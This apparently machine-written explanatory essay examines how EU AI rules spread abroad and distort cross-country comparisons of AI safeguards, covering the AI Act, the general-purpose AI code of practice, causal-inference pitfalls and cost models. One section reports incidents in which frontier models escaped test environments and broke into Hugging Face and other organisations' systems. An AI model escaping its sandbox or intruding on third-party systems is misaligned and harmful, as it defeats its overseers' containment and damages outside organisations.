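# The Brussels effect as a confound when comparing AI safeguards across jurisdictions

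## The Brussels effect and the EU's rules for AI

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU because of the size of its market. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and once it does, selling the same product everywhere is often cheaper than making separate versions. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named the pattern in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book, with cases such as chemicals, food safety and online privacy. The EU's AI Act of 2024, a general law on artificial intelligence, raises the question of whether rules on AI safeguards also spread this way. Safeguards are measures to reduce harm from an AI system, such as testing before release, incident reporting or labels on generated images.

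Suppose a developer in San Francisco publishes a frontier safety framework in early 2026, setting out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. California has just begun to require large developers to publish such a framework. The developer has also signed an EU code of practice that commits it to write one, and several developers had frameworks before either rule existed. Californian legislators, EU officials and the company's own safety team can all claim credit for the document, and each may be partly right. Working out what the Californian law achieved means working out what the company would have published without it, which depends on what EU rules required, of whom, and from what date.

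### Why a company would carry EU rules abroad

In Bradford's explanation, EU lawmakers regulate their own market and companies spread the rules abroad, with no need for diplomacy or imitation by foreign parliaments. She set out five conditions for this to happen.

The market has to be large enough that leaving it would cost a company more than complying. The regulator needs staff who can write detailed rules and the power to punish those who break them. The standards have to be strict, because a company that already obeys a tougher law at home has nothing to change. The targets have to be inelastic, by which Bradford meant that they cannot move away from the rule. Capital can leave for another jurisdiction when a government taxes or regulates it, but consumers in France stay there, so a seller cannot escape the rules protecting them by moving its headquarters. Finally, the product has to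 be nondivisible, meaning that the company cannot make one version for the EU and another for everyone else, or cannot do so at a reasonable cost.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted these conditions to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They redefined inelasticity in terms of demand, as whether customers still buy a product when compliance makes it more expensive or worse. They also replaced nondivisibility with the cost of differentiation, which is a matter of degree. That cost is high when a developer would have to split a product early in its development and then maintain two sets of technology, and low when engineers can make the change with a setting for each country.

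A company stays in the EU if its profit there, after the cost of complying, is higher than what it would earn by leaving. It then compares *D*, the cost of running a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world, with *N*, what it loses by giving everyone the compliant version (weaker features, lost sales, more paperwork). If *D* is larger than *N*, the company applies the EU rule worldwide. Market size and loyal demand mostly determine whether the company stays, and divisibility largely determines whether it then builds a second version. A lax EU rule would change nothing abroad, but a stricter rule also raises *N*, which gives the company more reason to build a separate version.

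### Obeying, extending and copying

People use "Brussels effect" loosely for several things that need different evidence. A US company that sells an image generator in Germany must mark its output as artificial, because the AI Act binds foreign providers as much as European ones. When the company marks pictures for German users, it is simply complying with the law. If it also marks pictures for users in Brazil, and no Brazilian law requires this, that is a *de facto Brussels effect*, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. If Brazil's congress then passes a marking rule modelled on the European one, that is a *de jure Brussels effect*, in which other governments adopt laws based on EU law.

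Obeying EU rules is harder to distinguish from extending them than the example suggests. The Act applies to some companies with no EU customers if people in the EU use what their systems produce. For example, it may cover a picture that an agency in Texas generates for a client's campaign in Spain. Some rules also apply to the model itself. When EU law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the developer tests it once, and a user in Texas gets whatever benefit the test brings, even though nobody at the company decided to extend the rule. The change outside the EU is still called a spillover because an EU rule caused it.

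It is hard to establish that governments have copied the EU, because similar laws can have a common source. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups the AI Act with laws in South Korea and Vietnam and with proposals in Canada and Brazil, since all of them regulate AI as a product, through product safety rules. Showing that this resemblance comes from copying would take evidence such as drafting records, or ministers naming the EU text as their model. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways the copying can happen: a government may judge the EU's blueprint good, EU negotiators may promote it in international bodies, the EU may attach it to trade terms, or companies may already be complying, which makes a local version easier to impose. Bradford adds that companies already bearing the cost of complying may lobby at home for the same rule, so that it binds their domestic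 rivals too. In that case the local law has its own force, but part of the credit for it belongs to the EU.

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto Brussels effect especially in systems that the draft AI Act classed as high-risk, including medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal technology. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and saw a modest chance of it for labels on generated content. They also noted that developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, might comply so that products built on their models would meet the rules. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, so the main forecast remains untested. The rules that bind frontier developers today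 come from a chapter that was not in the original proposal.

### What the AI Act demands, and of whom

Whether the Act applies depends on where a product goes, not where the company is based. Article 2, as it stands in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers every provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, from whatever country. It also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere when the output of their systems is used in the EU. This last clause applies to the Texan agency.

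A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is the Act's term for a model that can perform many kinds of task and that developers can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the obvious cases. Article 53 gives all providers of such models the same basic duties. They must:

- keep documentation of how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
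- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of authors and publishers to opt out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. According to recital 106 of the Act, the copyright duty applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever the training took place, so a rule formally limited to the European market can affect how models are trained elsewhere.

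Article 55 adds heavier duties for GPAI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level"; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. Most of what people call frontier AI safety falls under this article, and nearly all of it concerns the model itself, before customers in any country use it.

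The transparency duties in Article 50 affect users more directly. Providers must ensure that people are told when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and that machines can detect generated audio, images, video and text as AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

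### The code of practice and its signatories

The articles are short and general, and they don't explain what "state of the art" evaluation means. The GPAI Code of Practice is meant to supply the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to all GPAI providers. The transparency chapter is mainly a form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the copyright duty, such as respecting the signals websites use to keep crawlers out.

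The Safety and Security chapter applies to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Signatories commit to a written framework for managing such risks, and they must assess four in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. They set in advance the level of risk they will accept, report to the AI Office on each model, and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines. They must give the framework to the AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only so far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. This matters for the San Francisco developer because a company that puts its whole framework on its website has done more than the code requires, so something other than the code must explain the extra disclosure.

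The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. A signatory can show compliance by following the code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate for the purpose. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means. Because the Act still applies to non-signatories, it would be a mistake to use them as a comparison group unaffected by EU rules.

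In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The American ones were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and has to prove in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, were not on the list either.

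Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories on the first day, but the list had several fewer a year later. Anyone who uses a signature as evidence of EU influence should therefore check that the company was on the list at the relevant time.

### Dates, including those that moved

Many summaries of the AI Act now give wrong dates because the EU amended it in July 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) was still telling companies that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as hiring and education, would start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI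 has been published* confirms that the new date is 2 December 2027. The starting date for GPAI providers did not change.

| Date | What happened or takes effect |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without a chapter on general-purpose models |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act, which enters into force on 1 August |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | The code's first three drafts appear, in November, December and March |
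| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices start to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code, after the Act's deadline of 2 May |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission lists the first signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties start to apply to new models |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force, three days after publication |
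| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply; the Commission can enforce the GPAI duties and fine providers |
| August 2026 | The Commission uses its new powers for the first time, to request information from leading developers |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark generated content reaches systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 (a grace period from the omnibus); new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material apply |
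| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic are close |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models from before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (moved from 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (moved from 2 August 2027) |

The legal text and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* both give the dates when the omnibus was proposed and adopted.

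Two periods in this calendar are easy to misread. The first is August 2025 to August 2026, when the GPAI duties were law but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), enforcement begins one year after the duties start for new models and two years after for older ones. A safeguard from autumn 2025 may therefore be a response to an EU law that was not yet backed by fines. The second is the period before this month, when providers of image generators already on sale in July 2026 had no binding EU duty to mark the output. Any earlier marks came from anticipation of that duty, some other law or the company's own choice.

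### Does EU law reach inside a foreign laboratory?

The Commission faced a hard case almost as soon as it gained its new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

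All of this happened during testing by American companies, and part of it involved a model that was not for sale. Can the AI Office do anything about it?

The Commission's first requests for information, in August, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later told the Act's scientific panel that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more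 information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A breach of the Act could cost a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

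Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can go this far rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. Under the Act's definitions, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, so a model that stays on the company's own servers in California has not been placed on the market. The other trigger, "putting into service", applies to AI systems and not to bare models, and a company's own use counts only if it takes place in the EU. The facts also support the lawyers' argument, at least in OpenAI's case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes the company's technical report, which gave an "internal-only research model" the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

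Andrš nevertheless argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes the case in more detail. It reads the Act as applying once a company releases a system, even if only to its own staff. It argues that the Act also applies once someone in the EU uses the output, for example an employee in a European office who works with an internal system that runs abroad. Article 2(8) would then exempt only work done before any deployment, internal or external. This reading is plausible for a company with European staff, but weaker for a model that only researchers in San Francisco have used.

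The Commission seems to have a different argument in mind. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives this argument some support, since providers must deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, long before release. But Article 55 binds providers of models that are on the market or being prepared for it, and it applies much less clearly to a research model that is only used internally.

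There is one more narrow argument against applying the research exemption, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agent was in the real world when it was inside Hugging Face's servers. However, the Act uses the phrase "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

Incident reporting raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the law required OpenAI to do so, but warn that it may not require companies to report future incidents. The Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, to lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of fundamental-rights law, or to serious harm to property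 or the environment. An escape that a company catches before it does any damage could meet none of these criteria.

From the text of the law alone, the Commission's position looks sound for models already on sale in the EU, arguable for their unreleased successors, and weak for models used only for research. No court has ruled on it, and the Commission has issued no decision. Until one of them does, it will be unclear whether a company that tightened its test environments in the autumn of 2026 was obeying EU law, guarding against an investigation under a law that may not apply, or fixing a fault that had just embarrassed it in public.

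## How EU influence distorts a comparison between jurisdictions

When Californian legislators take credit for the San Francisco developer's safety framework, they imply that it would have been different if California had passed no law and everything else had stayed the same. Statisticians express such claims as a comparison of *potential outcomes*, in this case what the developer publishes with the law and what it publishes without it. *Causality*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, points out that either outcome is possible beforehand, but an observer can see at most one afterwards. The analyst has to infer the other, the counterfactual, usually from similar companies or places.

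"Everything else" includes the EU rule. With two rules that may each be present or absent, there are four potential outcomes:

| | No EU rule | EU rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| **No local law** | *A* | *B* |
| **Local law in force** | *C* | *D* |

We can observe today's safeguards only with both the EU rule and the local law in place. Given that the EU rule exists, the local law added the difference between today's safeguards and those the EU rule alone would have produced. An analyst who compares today with the time before either rule also credits the local law with the EU rule's effect.

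Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, calls *D* − *B* a switching effect, because it comes from switching one place's policy while every other place keeps its own. Its size can depend on what the other places already do. For example, a new clinic does more for a town when the surrounding towns have none. Similarly, a well-drafted local law may add little because companies already do what it requires in order to comply with EU rules.

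EU influence can distort a comparison of AI safeguards across jurisdictions in at least four ways, all of which people call "confounding". Correcting for one can make another worse.

### EU rules as a common cause

Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. An EU rule can lead another country's government to pass a similar law and, separately, lead companies to change what they offer there.

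In a hypothetical group of twenty countries outside the EU, ten trade heavily with it and ten trade little. Eight of the heavy traders and two of the others have copied the EU's rule on labelling AI-generated images. Companies label 80% of such images in every heavy-trading country and 20% in every other country, whether or not it has the law. The countries with a labelling law then average 68%, and those without one average 32%. The laws appear to have raised labelling by 36 percentage points, although they had no effect.

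The analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing countries with the same EU exposure, meaning that they depend equally on EU customers or that EU rules reach them equally. Among the heavy traders, companies label 80% of images whether or not their country has a law, so the apparent effect disappears. This works only if the analyst has measured exposure well and some heavily exposed countries have no law. If all ten heavy traders had copied the rule and none of the others had, the analyst could not separate the effect of local laws from the EU's influence.

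### Spillover into the comparison group

Suppose an analyst compares Germany with Britain to find out what the labelling rule achieved in Germany. If companies also label images for British users because of the EU rule, Britain doesn't show what would have happened in Germany without it.

Most methods for estimating effects rely on what Donald Rubin named the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. In Rubin's definition, which NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* quotes, a unit's outcome under a given treatment is the same whatever treatments the other units receive. Statisticians call a breach of this condition *interference*. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes direct interference, in which one unit's treatment acts directly on another unit's outcome. For example, a company might use its German settings in Britain. Interference can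 also work by contagion, as when a British firm with no EU customers adds labels because its competitors have them.

Economists studying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, ran into this problem. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, gives several reasons why countries outside the EU make doubtful comparison groups. One is the Brussels effect. Another is that the law also covers foreign sellers that target EU residents, such as a Canadian shop that ships to Europe. A third is that the law drew attention to privacy around the world. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper from the French data protection authority, also names the Brussels effect as an obstacle to finding an unaffected group.

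The problem affects careful studies too. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) measured the law's effect on web traffic and treated non-EU users of non-EU websites as unaffected. Yet *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) found that non-EU websites with non-EU audiences made 2.2% fewer requests to outside technology providers right after the law took effect, compared with 7.6% fewer for EU websites with EU audiences. Websites in the supposedly unaffected group were therefore changing, although this does not refute the first study, which measured a different outcome.

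Controlling for more variables does not solve this problem, because the EU rule has also changed the outcome in the jurisdiction meant to show what happens without it. The analyst needs either a comparison group that the rule does not reach or an estimate of how much of the rule's effect spilled over. The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Butts discusses two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US programme of incentives for businesses to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One compared the zones with mostly distant neighbourhoods that had applied and been rejected, and found that the programme significantly reduced poverty. The other compared them with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the programme also helped people just outside the zones.

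Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined terms for such cases, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens summarise in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016). A *direct* effect comes from changing a unit's own treatment while the others keep theirs. An *indirect* effect comes from changing the others' treatment while the unit keeps its own, and the *total* effect combines the two. For British users, a British law has a direct effect and the EU rule an indirect one. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) notes that indirect effects are zero when there is no interference, so an analyst who treats Britain as unaffected by the EU rule is assuming there is none. Hudgens and Halloran's estimation methods are less useful here because they sort units into groups that do not influence one another and assign treatments to them at random. EU law is not assigned at random, and a company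 that sells everywhere links all the groups.

### A local law that carries EU influence

Brazil's congress might pass a labelling law because the EU did, and Brazilian companies might then label images because Brazilian law requires it. In that case statisticians would call the local law a mediator, meaning a step between the EU rule and the outcome.

Suppose that 20 of 100 Brazilian firms with no customers abroad label images before any law exists, and 70 do so after Brazil copies the EU rule. If Brazil would never have legislated without the European model, the EU rule caused the whole rise of 50 percentage points. The Brazilian law also caused the whole rise, because EU law does not bind these firms and they would have carried on as before without a law at home. Both statements are true because the first compares the outcome with what would have happened without the EU rule, and the second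 with what would have happened without the Brazilian law. The shares of the rise credited to each law therefore need not add up to 100%.

The EU influences the hundred firms only through the Brazilian law. An analyst who controls for local law, by comparing only countries that have one or only countries that lack one, would therefore miss the EU's effect entirely.

Controlling for whether a country has a labelling law can also create a false pattern. Some governments pass these laws because they have close ties to the EU, and others because their voters are angry about deepfakes. Among countries with a law, those with weak EU ties will therefore tend to have angrier voters, who also give companies a reason to label images. Within this group, weak EU ties will go together with more labelling, so the EU's influence can appear to reduce labelling even where it increased it.

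To estimate the EU's whole effect on safeguards, an analyst should not adjust for local law, but should look separately for evidence that the EU prompted it. An estimate of the local law's effect should adjust for EU exposure, because exposure may have influenced both the law and the safeguards. Many studies estimate both effects from a single regression that includes both variables. The estimate for local law can be sound if exposure captures all the common causes, but the estimate for EU exposure omits everything the EU achieved by persuading governments to legislate.

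### Two causes, each sufficient alone

Under the usual legal test of causation, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened "but for" it. If Californian law and the EU code would each have been enough to make the San Francisco developer write a safety framework, and it would not have written one otherwise, then removing either one alone would leave the framework in place. Neither therefore counts as a cause under the test, even though removing both would remove the framework. In terms of the four potential outcomes, *A* is "no framework" and *B*, *C* and *D* are all "framework".

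It is more accurate to call the Californian law redundant for now than to conclude from *D* − *B* alone that it achieved nothing. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk systems once, and if it also postponed the duties behind the code, the Californian law would keep the framework in place. The analyst should therefore report what would have happened under each rule alone and under neither. The analyst can also divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could have arrived. Here it gives each rule half the credit, but this split is an accounting convention and does not predict what would happen if either rule disappeared.

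Many apparent ties of this kind disappear when the analyst defines the outcome narrowly. The EU code calls for no more than a published summary of a signatory's framework, so it can tie with the Californian law on whether a framework exists, but not on whether the company publishes it in full.

### How large the error can be

Suppose that without an EU rule, 30% of companies both inside and outside the EU would apply some safeguard. The rule raises this to 90% inside the EU, so its true effect there is 60 percentage points. If the *spillover share*, the fraction of that change which also occurs outside the EU, is 0.7, then adoption outside the EU rises by 0.7 × 60 = 42 percentage points.

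| | Without the EU rule | With the EU rule | Change caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the EU | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Outside the EU | 30% | 72% | 42 points |
| Gap | 0 points | 18 points | |

The EU rule also raised adoption outside the EU, from 30% to 72%. An analyst who compares the two places therefore finds a gap of 18 points and concludes that the rule had little effect. A campaign group outside the EU that started work in the month the rule took effect could claim credit for the 42-point rise, though it did nothing to bring it about.

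For the general case, let *b* be adoption without the EU rule, *T* the true effect inside the EU and *s* the spillover share. Then:

- adoption inside the EU = *b* + *T*
- adoption outside the EU = *b* + *sT*
- observed gap = (*b* + *T*) − (*b* + *sT*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*

The result is a special case of one that Butts derives and that Mealli and Viviens (2025) prove in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* without assuming anything about how the influence travels. Both works deal with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in a comparison group from the change in the group under the new rule. They show that this gives the effect on the group under the rule minus the spillover onto the comparison group. If *s* is 1, the gap is zero, so a rule that companies apply in full worldwide produces the same gap as a rule that everyone ignores.

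Dividing the gap by 1 − *s* gives the true effect, here 18 ÷ 0.3 = 60. The answer depends heavily on *s*, which cannot be calculated from the two adoption rates alone. Every row of the next table fits an observed 90% inside the EU and 72% outside.

| Adoption without the EU rule | True effect inside | Spillover share | Effect outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 18 points | 0 | 0 points |
| 60% | 30 points | 0.4 | 12 points |
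| 30% | 60 points | 0.7 | 42 points |
| 0% | 90 points | 0.8 | 72 points |

The analyst has to get either the baseline or the spillover share from other evidence. The 0.7 in the example is invented. Peukert and colleagues measured falls in requests to outside providers that would give roughly 0.3, if the GDPR caused both falls. There is no reason to expect AI safeguards to match either number.

### When the formula holds

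The simple formula requires equal baselines. If European companies were already more cautious, the gap includes that difference too. Difference-in-differences allows baselines to differ, as long as adoption would have changed by the same amount in both places without the rule.

Comparing changes inside and outside the EU also requires a baseline measured before the rules had any effect. EU rules take years to pass, and companies can read the drafts and adapt early. Suppose a third of the effect, both inside and outside the EU, had already occurred by the first measurement. Adoption then rises from 50% to 90% inside and from 44% to 72% outside, and the estimated effect drops from 18 points to 12. For GPAI models, whose providers could read draft codes from November 2024, a baseline from the summer of 2025 is probably too late.

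The formula assumes that nothing else changes adoption in only one of the two places. If a local law outside the EU adds 10 points, adoption there reaches 82% and the gap shrinks to 8. The formula also assumes that the safeguard is the same in both places. If a company gives EU users a legal right to object but gives everyone else a web form with no promise attached, it has not fully extended the safeguard, and a survey that counts the two as equal will overstate *s*. The share can vary between companies because the formula needs only the average effects.

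Finally, the gap can be read as an underestimate only if the spillover has the same sign as the effect. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that the direction of the error is otherwise uncertain, particularly when the treated units also influence one another. The worked example avoids this last problem by counting any influence EU countries have on each other as part of *T*.

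Mealli and Viviens illustrate the danger with David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. After New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, average employment in its fast-food restaurants rose by 0.59 full-time jobs, while in neighbouring Pennsylvania it fell by 2.16. Most of the apparent gain of 2.75 jobs from the higher wage comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, and workers crossing the border for better pay could have contributed to that fall. Similarly, if an AI company moved its safety staff from other markets to meet an EU deadline, the gap between the EU and those markets would exaggerate what the EU rule achieved.

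Weaker assumptions still allow some conclusions. If the analyst is confident only that the spillover is not negative, the true effect is at least as large as the gap. If company records show that at least 20 of the points gained outside the EU came from the EU rule, the true effect in the worked example is at least 18 + 20 = 38 points. If the effect outside is smaller in magnitude than the effect inside, the gap has the same sign as the true effect.

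### Galton's problem and the number of cases

Political scientists have long had reason to doubt that comparing more jurisdictions, say thirty instead of two, would solve these problems. Gilardi (2012) recounts in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* that Francis Galton heard a presentation comparing the customs of different societies at an anthropology conference in 1889. Galton objected that the societies might all have taken their customs from a single model, in which case the comparison had only one independent observation. Braun and Gilardi (2006) write that comparative researchers long knew about "Galton's problem" but treated it as an annoyance.

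Similar laws do not by themselves show that one jurisdiction influenced another. Gilardi (2016) uses a definition of diffusion in which one adoption changes the probability that others will follow. Two parliaments that ban deepfakes after the same scandal may have responded to the scandal without influencing each other. Besides the routes already described for EU law, influence can also work through competition for investment or a sense of what has become normal. In the earlier work, Gilardi gives the example of a study that traced the spread of data-protection laws to harmonisation within international organisations.

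AI safeguards in different countries depend on each other, both because governments borrow each other's laws and because the same few companies operate in most of the countries. Suppose an analyst records whether eight developers apply a safeguard in each of twenty countries. If each developer makes one decision for the whole world, the 160 entries reflect only eight decisions, and an analyst who treats the entries as independent will report a margin of error about four and a half times too small. If all eight developers are following the same EU code, there are fewer than eight independent decisions.

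Geographic distance doesn't show which countries are independent either. Gilardi mentions Ticino and Valais, two Swiss cantons that share a border but are connected only by a mountain road that is closed for most of the year, so they can hardly compete for each other's taxpayers. For AI safeguards, the relevant link is usually a shared supplier. Japan may be closely linked to the EU because the same American companies serve both, while a country on the EU's border may be only weakly linked if its people mostly use Chinese models. Adding more countries like Japan would make the worked example's estimate of 18 points look more precise without moving it closer to 60.

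## Judging whether a safeguard can be confined to the EU

An analyst can roughly estimate the spillover share from how hard it would be for a company to confine the safeguard to the EU. The share is probably high if that would take a second training run, but could be close to zero if it would take one line of code.

### When one version is cheaper than two

The question arises only for companies that stay in the EU market, and large American developers have strong reasons to stay. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a Washington think tank's critique of the Act, reports that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

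A company that stays has to pay the fixed costs of complying there, such as building a filter or designing a test. It pays them whether it then runs one version or two, so they drop out of the choice. What remains is the comparison between *D*, the cost of a second version, and *N*, the loss from giving everyone the compliant one. Siegmann and Anderljung count gains abroad as well as costs, so *N* can be written as *K* − *G*, and the company extends the EU standard if

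*D* > *K* − *G*

where *K* is the yearly cost of applying the EU standard outside the EU (including sales lost because the product is slower or less capable), and *G* is the yearly benefit of doing so, for example from customers who trust the product more.

Here are three invented cases, in millions of euros a year:

| Safeguard | *D* | *K* | *G* | *K* − *G* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
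| Removing dangerous biology from the training data | 200 | 30 | 5 | 25 | Extend |
| Human review of an AI decision, on request | 1 | 20 | 4 | 16 | Confine |
| A notice that the user is talking to an AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Extend, narrowly |

The first safeguard is expensive to split because the company would have to train a second model. Human review is cheap to split but expensive to extend, since reviewing two million requests from outside the EU at €10 each would cost €20 million. For the notice, splitting and extending both cost so little that a few irritated customers could reverse the decision.

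A company's size also affects whether it extends the right abroad. If a smaller company faced the same €1 million cost of keeping two versions but expected only 50,000 requests from abroad, human review of those requests would cost €0.5 million, so it would extend the right even if doing so brought no other benefit. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, predicts more generally that when cost is the reason for extending a standard, small firms should do it more often than large ones, as should firms that earn much of their revenue in the strict jurisdiction.

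Besides the engineering costs, a company that keeps two versions has to work out which customers EU law protects, and it may need separate paperwork for regulators elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected identification to be cheap, since a good-faith check of the user's internet address would probably be enough. Mistakes could still be expensive, because the Act bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover. Nagrath puts Microsoft's revenue for the 2025 financial year at $281.7 billion, so a fine of 3%, the limit for providers of general-purpose models, would be about $8.5 billion, compared with the roughly $13 billion a year that Microsoft then expected from its whole AI business.

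A company that already sells different versions in different regions has paid part of the cost of separating them, so it is more likely to keep them separate when a new rule arrives.

The inequality also assumes that a product that meets EU rules meets everyone else's. Frankenreiter calls such standards *nested*. The rules on safety frameworks are not nested, because California's law is stricter on publication and the EU code has requirements that California's law lacks. A single worldwide framework has to combine the strictest parts of both, and an analyst has to trace each part to its source.

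### From the model to the user

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Developers usually train one such file and copy it to data centres around the world. Users in Texas and Frankfurt therefore get answers from identical weights, and anything the developer included in training or left out affects both.

The software around a model can treat users in the EU differently from users elsewhere. It can estimate a user's location from an internet address, account or bill, and then switch on a filter, display a notice or add hidden instructions to the user's question. How easily a company can confine a safeguard to the EU depends largely on whether the safeguard is built into the model's weights or into this software.

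Safeguards applied during **model training** are the hardest to confine to the EU. If a developer leaves out a newspaper's archive because the publisher has opted out of data mining under EU law, the model will lack that archive in Brazil too, unless the developer trains a separate model. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split this early in development *early forking*. A split at the fine-tuning stage, a shorter round of training on selected examples, costs much less. Some rules encourage a split. The draft Act called for the data for high-risk systems to reflect the place where people would use them, which could have led companies to train separate European models.

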